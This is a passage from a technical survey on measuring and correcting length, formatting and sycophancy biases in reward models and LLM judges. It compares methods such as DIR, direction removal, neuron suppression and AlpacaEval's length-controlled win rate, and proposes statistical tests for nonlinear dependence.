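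- The curve at greater lengths is unknown. Training on a more varied dataset gave best-of-8 responses of about 1,600 characters and raised the length-controlled win rate from 62.00% to 66.59%. The responses became only 2% shorter, and there is no plot of reward against length for this model.

### A label for longer or shorter

DIR, Li and colleagues' method, aims to reduce mutual information, which would capture changes in spread as well as curved relationships. But they found it too hard to predict the number of tokens from the hidden states, so they replaced length with a label $b$ that is 1 if the chosen response is longer than the rejected one and 0 otherwise. A small classifier predicts $b$ from the difference between the two responses' hidden states, and the reward model learns to reduce a CLUB estimate of the information the hidden states carry about $b$.

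The chosen response always comes first in these pairs, so the reward model's predicted preference is whether the model ranks the pair correctly. Complete success would make this prediction independent of $b$, so the model would be equally accurate whether the chosen response is the longer or the shorter one. Zhao and colleagues tested this condition, and the preference for medium length described above satisfies it.

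The label also discards the size of the difference, so a response that is one token longer gets the same label as one that is a thousand tokens longer. A reward model might prefer the longer response when the difference exceeds 300 words and the shorter one otherwise. If both kinds of pair are equally common and the human choices are unrelated to length, the prediction carries no information about $b$. Best-of-N would still be sensitive to length, particularly when the candidates include a few very long responses.

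DIR penalises information about the label in the hidden states, which is stricter than penalising it in the prediction alone. But the penalty depends on one small classifier, and another classifier may still be able to predict the label from the hidden states when this one cannot. Training a new, larger classifier on the finished model's hidden states would test for this.

Although Li and colleagues criticise earlier methods for relying on the Pearson correlation, their own main measure of length bias is the Pearson correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench. It fell from 0.533 for an ordinary reward model to 0.468. A rival debiasing method, ALBM, had 0.560. They also varied the weight $\lambda$ on the debiasing term:

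| Weight $\lambda$ | Correlation with length | RM-Bench Easy (%) | RM-Bench Hard (%) | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary model) | 0.533 | 89.2 | 42.8 | 91.0 |
| 1 (default) | 0.468 | 88.9 | 47.9 | 92.0 |
| 10 | 0.406 | 74.9 | 64.4 | 87.0 |

At the default weight, the difference between Easy and Hard was 41 points, compared with 46 for the ordinary model, so the version that Li and colleagues recommend kept most of the preference for richer style. At ten times that weight, the difference fell to 10 points, but accuracy on RewardBench also fell.

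In the last row of the table, the preference between styles is much weaker, but the correlation is still 0.406. This may be because much of the correlation comes from differences between prompts. DIR compares only the two responses to one prompt, so its penalty does not directly reduce higher scores on prompts that draw longer answers. The reported correlation pools all prompts, so it includes these differences.

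How much the remaining correlation matters depends on whether it holds within prompts or between them. If a correlation of 0.468 held among the responses to each prompt, and length and reward were jointly Gaussian, best-of-8 would choose responses 0.67 standard deviations longer than average. The figure for the ordinary model would be 0.76, so the correction would have achieved little. If the correlation lay entirely between prompts, it would not affect best-of-N. After reinforcement learning with DIR, a Llama model's answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the original model, which is some evidence against a strong preference for length within prompts. However, answers also shrank to 692 tokens with a Skywork reward model that had no such correction, so average answer length is a weak test. Li and colleagues could settle the question by reporting the average correlation within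 prompts and a curve fitted with a separate constant for each prompt.

A two-valued label is a better fit for features that have only two values. For formatting, Li and colleagues added training pairs in which the same response appeared with and without bold type, and labelled the bold version as better. These made up 0.7% of the pairs, yet the ordinary reward model preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the model trained with DIR. For lists, the figures were 92.5% and 52.0%.

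A reward model's win rate would be near 50% if bold type had no effect on its scores, but also if bold type greatly raised the scores for half of the prompts and greatly lowered them for the other half. The size of the score differences would distinguish the two cases, because the differences should all be close to zero in the first.

Correcting a reward model for a second feature can weaken the correction for the first. Li and colleagues trained a model with flattery planted in 40% of its responses and corrected for length, then for length and flattery together. The correlation with length was 0.481 for the ordinary model, 0.424 with the length term alone and 0.445 with both terms, so adding the flattery term reversed about a third of the improvement. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty could raise expressed confidence, so an audit after debiasing should also cover features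 the method did not target.

### Matching whole distributions

In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), Wang, Zhao and colleagues proposed causal rewards, which are meant to stay the same if only the spurious feature changes. Their training penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel-based measure of the difference between two distributions.

The penalty's guarantee depends on which groups it compares. If it compares the scores of responses in different length bins using a characteristic kernel, driving every comparison to zero would make the score independent of the bin. This condition is stronger than the one in FiMi-RM because it covers the spread and extremes of the scores. It would rule out Example B, but the reward model could still prefer certain lengths within a bin. Narrower bins therefore give a stronger guarantee, but leave fewer responses for each comparison.

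With a wide kernel, the MMD is also much less sensitive to a change in spread than to a change in average. A developer who stops training when the penalty is small could therefore have corrected the average but not the spread.

Li and colleagues argue that the distribution-matching penalty makes chosen and rejected responses look alike, which risks giving the same scores to responses of different quality. This would be a serious problem for any penalty that compares chosen responses directly with rejected ones. Comparing long with short responses separately among the chosen and among the rejected would avoid it, since quality differences between the two sets could remain. Li and colleagues did not test causal rewards against DIR because the code was not public.

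Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) also aim for full independence in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that hidden factors generate each prompt and response, and that some depend on a measured spurious attribute $S$, such as length, while the rest are independent of it. They prove that a model fitted to this process can recover the independent factors, up to a reversible transformation. If a reward model were trained only on those factors, no property of its reward distribution, including the average and spread, would depend on $S$.

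The proof assumes, among other things, that the text determines the factors exactly and that changing $S$ shifts the distribution of the spurious factors in a sufficiently rich way. It requires only two values of $S$, so a label such as short or long could be enough. The practical method estimates the factors with a neural network, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

A more basic problem is that the method keeps only what is independent of $S$. If longer answers contain more correct facts, the number of correct facts depends on length, so the method must discard that information along with the padding. The resulting reward model could pass a perfect HSIC test on length but be unable to reward completeness. Requiring only conditional independence given quality would avoid this loss, but conditional independence is much harder to test or enforce.

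Ng and colleagues also consider the case where nobody has measured the spurious attribute. Their method then looks for factors that all human raters use, on the assumption that each rater has different biases. This would remove one rater's preference for exclamation marks but not a preference for length that every rater shares, because the theory cannot distinguish a bias common to all raters from a value they all hold.

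### Removing directions from the hidden states

Fein and colleagues correct finished reward models without retraining them. They collect pairs of responses that differ in one feature, such as verbose and concise solutions to the same maths problem, and average the hidden states of each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$. The correction removes the part of each hidden state $h$ that lies along it:

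$$h' = h-(p^\top h)\,p .$$

When the final layer is linear, so that $r=w^\top h+c$, this has an exact consequence. The average hidden states of the two groups, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, differ by a multiple of $p$. Removing $p$ therefore makes them equal, and so are the average scores:

$$w^\top(\mu_+'-\mu_-')=0 .$$

The correction thus guarantees mean independence for a feature with two values on the data used to find the direction, but the spread can still differ between the two groups. For example, a hidden number that is ±1 for concise answers and ±2 for verbose ones averages zero in both groups, so it contributes nothing to $p$ and the correction leaves it in place. The guarantee also doesn't cover answers of a third, intermediate length.

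The main test for length used grade-school maths problems. For each one, the reward model had to prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the verbose correct ones 477. The accuracies were as follows (in %):

| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
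| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 0.6B) | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect responses when their lengths were similar, so its 83.7% accuracy came from rewarding length. After the correction, its accuracy was slightly below chance on both versions.

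The developers of the four newer models had selected training data to prevent a preference for verbosity. This went too far, and the models often ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one. The correction reduced this bias against long solutions but left gaps of 3 to 6 points. For Skywork-V2 (Llama, 8B), the improvement on verbose solutions was not statistically significant.

Across the five models, the same correction reduced the average magnitude of correlations within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on the maths problems. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues did not reuse the direction from maths but found a new one, using the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each prompt. A direction found on one kind of prompt may therefore not work well on another. Because they did not use responses of medium length to find the AlpacaEval direction,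 a hump in reward at those lengths could remain.

Correcting a reward model does not necessarily improve its selection of responses. On the maths problems, average best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from the DeBERTa model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval, the corrected version of Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 won only 46.2% of length-controlled comparisons with the original, a significant loss.

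Fein and colleagues checked the correction for wider damage by testing whether accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than 5 percentage points. It did, but 5 points was also roughly the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in the scale of rewards. Removing the position directions from Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) lowered its accuracy only from 85.4% to 85.3%, but cut the average gap between good and bad responses from 10.68 reward points to 6.94. If another feature's effect stayed the same in reward points, it would now be about 50% larger relative to the effect of quality.

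The correction had uneven effects on other features. It almost eliminated the average penalty for hedging, but its effect on position bias varied by model. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for the DeBERTa model, but only from 17.2 to 16.0 for the smallest Skywork model, and it didn't fall at all for Skywork-V2 (Llama, 8B). The standard deviation is a good measure here because it reflects any pattern in the four averages, including a preference for the middle options that a straight line fitted to positions A to D would miss.

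The method did not reliably remove agreement with the user. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 was right and the user was wrong, the correction reduced the model's agreement with the user from 50.0% to 36.2%. But when the model was wrong and the user was right, agreement fell further, from 82.6% to 37.2%. On the maths questions, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7% after the correction. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful signals. DIR did better with flattery, but the feature in that test was a planted phrase, "Yes, you are right", which is easier to separate from the content of an answer.

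Fein and colleagues also put sensitivity to other models' writing styles in the resistant group. Their evidence is a test in which they train a linear classifier to detect a feature in the hidden states, remove the direction it uses and train another. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier ranks a random example with the feature above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing:

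| Feature | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Position | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Model style | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |
| Agreement with wrong or right suggestions | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |

The two categories fit these figures only roughly. Style was initially harder to detect than length, but in some models, removing one direction left less information about style than about length. In the smallest Skywork model, a second classifier still detected length with an AUC of 0.77. All the classifiers were linear, so even an AUC of 0.51 doesn't rule out information that a nonlinear classifier could recover.

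Shinoda and colleagues intervene earlier in the network. They compute the Spearman correlation between each neuron's activation and each of five features, including length and bold type, and select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. When the reward model scores a response, they replace those neurons' activations with their medians. A neuron that responds most to responses of medium length has a rank correlation near zero, so the method would not select it.

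Shinoda and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid the trade-offs of other corrections, since accuracy on the Easy split hardly falls. But in the table of RM-Bench results above, the difference between Easy and Hard also hardly falls for GRM, from 41.0 to 38.6 points, and it rises slightly for FsfairX. On RewardBench, FsfairX was 17.2 points more accurate when the better response was the longer one, both before and after the intervention. This is probably because they chose the number of neurons to maximise accuracy on a sample of RewardBench, which favours leaving a feature alone if it helps there. Their test for bold type is also weak, because when the better response had less bold type, every version of both models scored either 66.67% or 100%, which would be consistent with a subset of only three pairs.

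### Tests reported and tests still needed

The conditions in the second column follow from each method's design and describe the best result the method could achieve. The tests in the last column assume prompts that were not used in the correction.

| Method | Condition targeted | Test reported | Test still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Removal of a fixed slope | Accuracy on Easy and Hard splits, and by which response is longer | Curve of average score within prompts, and spread by length |
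| ODIN | Zero Pearson correlation | Pearson and rank correlations | Cross-fitted correlation ratio, and spread by length |
| FiMi-RM by Zhao and colleagues | Mean independence across pooled prompts | Accuracy by which response is longer, and binned averages | Correlation ratio within prompts, HSIC on the residuals, and responses over 300 tokens |
| DIR by Li and colleagues | No information about which response in a pair is longer | Pooled Pearson correlation, and win rates for bold type and lists | Curve within prompts, score difference against size of length difference, and a new classifier |
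| Causal rewards | Same distribution in every group compared | Sycophancy with a planted phrase | HSIC with exact lengths, and accuracy among responses of similar length |
| Independent factors by Ng and colleagues | Full independence from the measured attribute | Experiments on synthetic and text data | HSIC on new responses, and a check for lost quality information |
| Direction removal by Fein and colleagues | Equal average scores in two groups | Accuracy on concise and verbose answers, correlation within prompts, and a second linear classifier | Three or more lengths, spread of score differences, and a nonlinear classifier |
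| Neuron suppression by Shinoda and colleagues | No rank-correlated signal from the selected neurons | Accuracy when the better response has more or less of a feature | Average score and spread for each feature, with enough pairs for bold type |
| Reweighting in *Patterning in Practice* | Chosen changes in loss on the benchmark's splits | Accuracy on Easy, Normal and Hard splits | All nine style combinations, with length and formatting varied separately |

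## Auditing language models used as judges

Most corrections for reward models need access to the weights or training data. A judge is often a closed commercial model, so the auditor sees only its grades or verdicts. These can change when the auditor reruns the judge or reverses the order of the two answers being compared.

### Grades with few levels

If a judge grades 1,000 responses on a scale from 1 to 7, most grades are tied with many others. Formulas for continuous scores, such as the variance of $0.4/n$ for Chatterjee's coefficient, then no longer apply. Permutation tests still work because shuffling the grades preserves the ties.

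If HSIC uses a kernel that only checks whether two grades are equal, it treats grades 6 and 7 as no more similar than 1 and 7. This kernel can detect any pattern, but it has less power to detect a steady shift towards higher grades. A distance kernel, or a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of one or two grades, uses the order of the grades. Mutual information can be estimated by counting the responses in each combination of length bin and grade, but the estimate still needs a shuffled baseline. With ten length bins, seven grades and 1,000 responses, independent data give an estimate of about 0.027 nats, which is the mutual information of two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.23.

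The top of the scale can create a curve by itself. Ordered logistic regression allows for this by modelling the chance of each grade or lower:

$$P(g\le k\mid L)=\sigma\big(c_k-s(L)\big).$$

Here $s(L)$ is the judge's underlying leaning at length $L$, and the cutoffs $c_k$ divide it into grades. On a five-point scale with cutoffs at −3, −1, 1 and 3, raising $s$ from 0 to 2, 4 and 6 moves the average grade from 3.0 to 3.9, 4.7 and 4.9. The average flattens near the top of the scale even though $s$ rises in equal steps. If a straight line for $s$ predicts held-out grades as well as a spline does, the bend in the average probably comes from the scale. Grades often crowd near the top. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), nine language models graded one another's answers, and most of the average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0.

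This regression assumes that length shifts all the grades in the same direction. To check whether length also changes the spread of grades, the auditor can fit a separate logistic curve for each threshold. If long answers get more varied grades, the chance of a 6 or higher rises with length while the chance of a 2 or higher falls.

### Verdicts and ties

A verdict can be coded as 1 if the judge picks response A and 0 if it picks B. The probability of a 1 determines the verdict's distribution, so its spread can't vary with the lengths unless its mean does. Mean independence is therefore the same as independence, and the correlation ratio is zero only if the verdict is independent of the lengths. The choice of kernel on the verdict matters only up to a constant factor.

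The form of the length term matters much more. Two natural choices for a logistic regression are

$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{A wins})=m(L_A)-m(L_B)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \operatorname{logit}P(\text{A wins})=h(L_A-L_B).$$

The curve $m$ can represent a preference for medium length. The curve $h$ can represent a judge that reacts differently to small and large gaps in length. The function $h$ must be odd, meaning $h(-d)=-h(d)$, so that swapping the labels A and B swaps the result. An auditor with enough pairs can fit a smooth function of both lengths, which covers both patterns.

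If the judge can also declare a tie, the average verdict may not be enough to detect a dependence on length. Suppose the judge declares a tie in 60% of pairs when the lengths are close and 20% when they are far apart, and splits the rest evenly between the longer and the shorter answer. With ties coded as ½, the average is ½ at every length gap, although the share of ties depends strongly on the gap. HSIC with the equality kernel on the three outcomes would detect this dependence, as would a separate regression for whether the verdict is a tie.

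### Repeating the grading

A 50% win rate at some length gap could come from a judge that in effect flips a coin on every pair, or from one that consistently prefers the longer answer in half the pairs and the shorter in the other half. Running the judge twice on each pair would distinguish them, because the first judge would repeat its verdict half the time and the second would always repeat it. The judge's probability for each choice, which AlpacaEval uses, gives the same information in a single run.

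For grades, repetition splits the variance at each length into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g\mid L)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_i\mid L)}_{\text{between responses}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2\mid L]}_{\text{between runs}},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average grade that response $i$ would get over many runs and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its grades. With $K$ runs per response, the auditor estimates $\sigma_i^2$ by the sample variance $s_i^2$. The variance between responses is then the variance of their observed average grades, minus the average $s_i^2$ divided by $K$. Here is an example with five runs:

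| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of single grades | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Average variance between runs | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Variance of five-run averages | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Variance between responses | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The spread of single grades more than doubles, but all of the increase is noise between runs. This noise still matters if a developer runs best-of-N on single grades, because long answers are more likely to get a high grade by chance. To test whether the noise depends on length, the auditor can use $s_i^2$, the variance of a response's grades across runs, as the score and apply any test of whether the average score depends on length. When shuffling, the auditor must keep all the runs for a response together, since they are not separate responses.

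Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts doesn't remove errors that the judge makes every time, so it wouldn't remove a consistent length preference. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled repeated verdicts from the same judge on LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately misleading pairs. The errors were correlated across repeats at 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. For the smallest Qwen3 model, a majority vote of five was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for one verdict.

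Unreadable verdicts can also distort the curve. In an experiment where judges debated, Yang and colleagues counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for A and did not record how often this happened. If long answers cause more unreadable verdicts and each pair appears in both orders, these default votes pull the win rate towards 50% at large length gaps, which looks like a length preference that fades. The auditor should record unreadable verdicts as a separate outcome and test whether they depend on length.

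### Reversing the order

On LLMBar, reversing the order of the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 judge and 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax judges. *Judging the Judges* gave five judges pairs of identical answers and found that their average preference for either position was at most 4 percentage points. These results are compatible because a judge could favour the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, so that many verdicts change but the average preference is near zero. Some reversals are noise, so the auditor should compare their rate with the rate of disagreement between two runs in the same order.

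Showing the judge every pair in both orders keeps a preference for position from being mistaken for a preference for length. In the length test in *Judging the Judges*, the longer answer came first in 34 of 50 pairs, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have chosen the longer one 68% of the time. The measured position preference was too small to affect the result much in that test. The regression should also include order and its interaction with length, in case the judge favours longer answers only when they come first.

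### The length term in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate comes from a logistic regression on the judge's preferences. For an evaluated model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, Dubois and colleagues fit

$$P(m\text{ wins})=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{d}{\mathrm{std}(d)}\big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big),$$

where $d$ is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's. The $\theta$ terms represent overall quality, and $\gamma_x$ represents the instruction's difficulty, which can affect the two models differently. After fitting, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. The result estimates the win rate if both answers had been the same length.

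The function $\tanh$ is 0 at a gap of zero, 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and never more than 1. The term can fit a preference for longer or shorter answers that grows with the gap and then levels off. It has only one coefficient per model, so it can't fit a preference that levels off at a different point, reverses as the gap grows or is asymmetric between longer and shorter answers.

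The length term in length-controlled AlpacaEval can't absorb a preference for medium length. Suppose a judge prefers answers of 300 words, the baseline's answers are all 300 words, and an equally good model writes 200 words half the time and 400 the other half. If the model wins 40% of comparisons at either length, the fitted length coefficient $\phi$ is zero and the model term $\theta_m$ absorbs the whole penalty. The length-controlled win rate stays at 40%, although it would be 50% if the answers were equally long. Dubois and colleagues note that any odd term centred on zero would keep the win rate symmetric between model and baseline, so $h$, the function of the length difference, could be a spline. Detecting a preference for medium length requires the term $m(L_m)-m(L_b)$, where $m$ is a function of a single answer's length. This term also keeps the win rate symmetric.

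The correction removes much of the sensitivity to wordiness. It shrank the gap in win rate between GPT-4's detailed and concise answers from 41 to 10 percentage points, and raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Some dependence on length remains. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a Llama 3 model to obey word limits. As the limit varied, the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, with one setting doing best. The judge may still have a preference for a certain length, but a tighter limit also forces the model to leave things out.

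### A preference that reverses

Suppose two answers are always equally good and differ by either 100 or 500 words, each in half the pairs. The judge picks the longer answer 80% of the time when the gap is small and 20% when it is large. Overall, it picks the longer answer exactly 50% of the time. If each answer is equally likely to be the longer one, fitting only AlpacaEval's length term gives $\phi=-0.90$:

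| Gap | Longer answer chosen | Fitted by the length term |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 80% | 44% |
| 500 words | 20% | 31% |
| All pairs | 50% | 38% |

The fit shows a mild preference for shorter answers at both gaps, which is wrong for half the pairs. The correlation ratio between gap and verdict is 0.36, and the mutual information is 0.28 bits. A test of whether the longer answer's win rate differs between the two gaps would need only about 22 independent pairs for 80% power.

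The correction can make an accurate win rate inaccurate. Suppose a model's answers are as good as the baseline's but always longer, by 100 or 500 words equally often. Its raw win rate is 50%, which is correct. The regression without the instruction term fits the win rates at both gaps exactly, with $\theta_m-\theta_b=3.83$, so the length-controlled win rate is 98%. This happens because the regression extrapolates the steep fall in win rate between 100 and 500 words back to a gap of zero, where it has no data.

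Dubois and colleagues anticipated that their length correction could be gamed. When they cut GPT-4's bad answers to a few characters, the regression attributed the losses to length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

Among answers of 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 words, this judge usually picks each answer over the one 100 words shorter, yet it usually picks the 100-word answer over the 600-word one. No score for individual answers could reproduce these preferences, because they form a cycle. A regression with $m(L_A)-m(L_B)$ therefore can't represent them, but one with a flexible $h$ can.

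### Style control in public rankings

Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes rather than a judge's, but its correction for style is similar. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a Bradley-Terry regression with four extra terms, for length and for the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Each feature enters as

$$\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B},$$

which LMSYS then normalises. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 differ by 0.33.

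The formula equals $\tanh\big(\tfrac12\ln(f_A/f_B)\big)$, so it applies AlpacaEval's bounded shape to the ratio of lengths instead of their difference. It can fit a steady preference but not one that peaks or reverses. Because the terms are added together, it also can't represent a preference for bullet points only in long answers. For formatting counts, one bold phrase against none and fifty against none both give the maximum value of 1.

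Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for the others. If normalising gives the feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equal rival wins 56% of the time. The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational and could confound length with quality, since step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and better.

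LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. If each level has its own coefficient, the sentiment term could capture a nonlinear preference that the other terms can't, such as favoring mildly positive answers over both neutral and very positive ones.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) uses the raw difference in tokens, so a gap of 4,000 tokens counts twice as much as one of 2,000. It also plots the results of human comparisons against that difference. The left answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. If the two sides are symmetric, the remaining 13% were ties. The win rate rose with the difference, which is evidence against a reversal like the one above, at least on average. But the plot pools all models, so it can't show whether people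 prefer longer answers or wordier models are better. A plot of differences can also hide a preference that peaks at some length.

### Studies that looked for more than a straight line

Some checks of judges are entirely linear. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) had a judge grade human-written maths problems that should all have received full marks, so any pattern in the grades was an error. The grades were correlated with the length and difficulty of the problem, but these correlations were no longer significant after a linear adjustment for the length of the judge's explanation. The paper's "unbiased" scores were built on one linear term for that length. A hump-shaped dependence on length could pass this check. Because every problem deserved the same grade, plotting the average grade by length would have been an easy way to look for one.

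Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested a curved relation between judge and human ratings, but not between judge ratings and answer length. To find out whether judges favour their own answers, they collected human ratings of 5,364 answers as a measure of quality. Their regression predicts the judge's rating from the human rating, with an added term for the judge's own answers. If the true relation between the two ratings is curved, fitting a straight line could make a judge appear to favour its own answers when it doesn't. Replacing the line with cubic splines left the main conclusions unchanged, including that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favour their own answers.

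The analysis included length only through a $\tanh$ term like AlpacaEval's. The judges rated longer answers higher, but this association effectively disappeared after adjustment for the human ratings. This is evidence that the judges don't have a steady preference for length beyond the one people have. However, if that extra preference rose with length and then fell, the term's coefficient could still be near zero. If the human raters also overvalued length, the adjustment would hide that bias in the judges.

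PolyBench, a benchmark of questions about polymer chemistry, provides a clearer sign of nonlinear dependence. Mohanty, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks*, used GPT-OSS-20B to grade answers from 1 to 7. The Pearson correlation between length and grade was between 0.03 and 0.15 for the three models they examined. The average number of words at each grade shows more:

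| Grade | Phi-4 | Qwen-2.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 45 | 35 | 34 |
| 3 | 66 | 50 | 103 |
| 4 | 63 | 51 | 63 |
| 5 | 66 | 64 | 255 |
| 6 | 72 | 69 | 143 |
| 7 | 37 | 28 | 92 |

For all three models, answers with the top grade were much shorter than those one grade below. Mohanty and colleagues take this as a sign that verbosity has little effect on the grades. The pattern is evidence against a simple reward for length, but it also suggests that length and grade are dependent in a way the correlation barely reflects.

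The table gives the average length at each grade, so it doesn't show how the average grade changes with length. For Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, the average length is low at both ends of the grading scale, which would happen if short answers got more varied grades than long ones, as in example B. This could occur even if the judge ignores length, because questions with short answers may be simply right or wrong, while longer explanations earn partial credit. Plotting the mean and spread of the grades by length, separately for each type of question, would help show whether the judge itself responds to length.

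### A controlled test of five judges

*Judging the Judges* avoids differences between questions by comparing two versions of the same answer. For length, it used 50 pairs in which a language model had expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding new facts. An unbiased judge should call these a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one:

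| Judge | Length bias score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Another 25 pairs each contained a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even those that penalised padding favoured useful detail.

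Formatting had a larger effect. The score for preferring Markdown over plain text with the same content was 0.10 for GPT-4o and 0.40 to 0.76 for the other judges. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

With 50 pairs, the length scores are imprecise. If Claude rarely answered "tie", the 95% interval for its score runs from about −0.40 to 0.16, so its preference for short answers may be due to chance. The interval for Llama, from 0.19 to 0.69, excludes zero.

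The score can't detect a curved effect, because all the expansions were roughly the same size. The judge in the reversal example could score well above or below zero depending on how much longer the expanded answers were. A score near zero, like GPT-4o's, could also mean mostly ties or an even split between firm preferences for the longer and shorter versions. The padding test by Yang and colleagues can't detect a curved effect either, because it added one fixed string of text.

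An auditor could test for a nonlinear length preference by expanding each answer to 1.25, 2 and 4 times its length and comparing every pair of versions in both orders. For each comparison, the auditor would report how often the judge picks the longer version, picks the shorter one or declares a tie. A reversal would appear as a preference for the longer version at small expansions and the shorter version at large ones, or the opposite. A preference for medium length would appear as a version that beats both the shorter and the longer ones.
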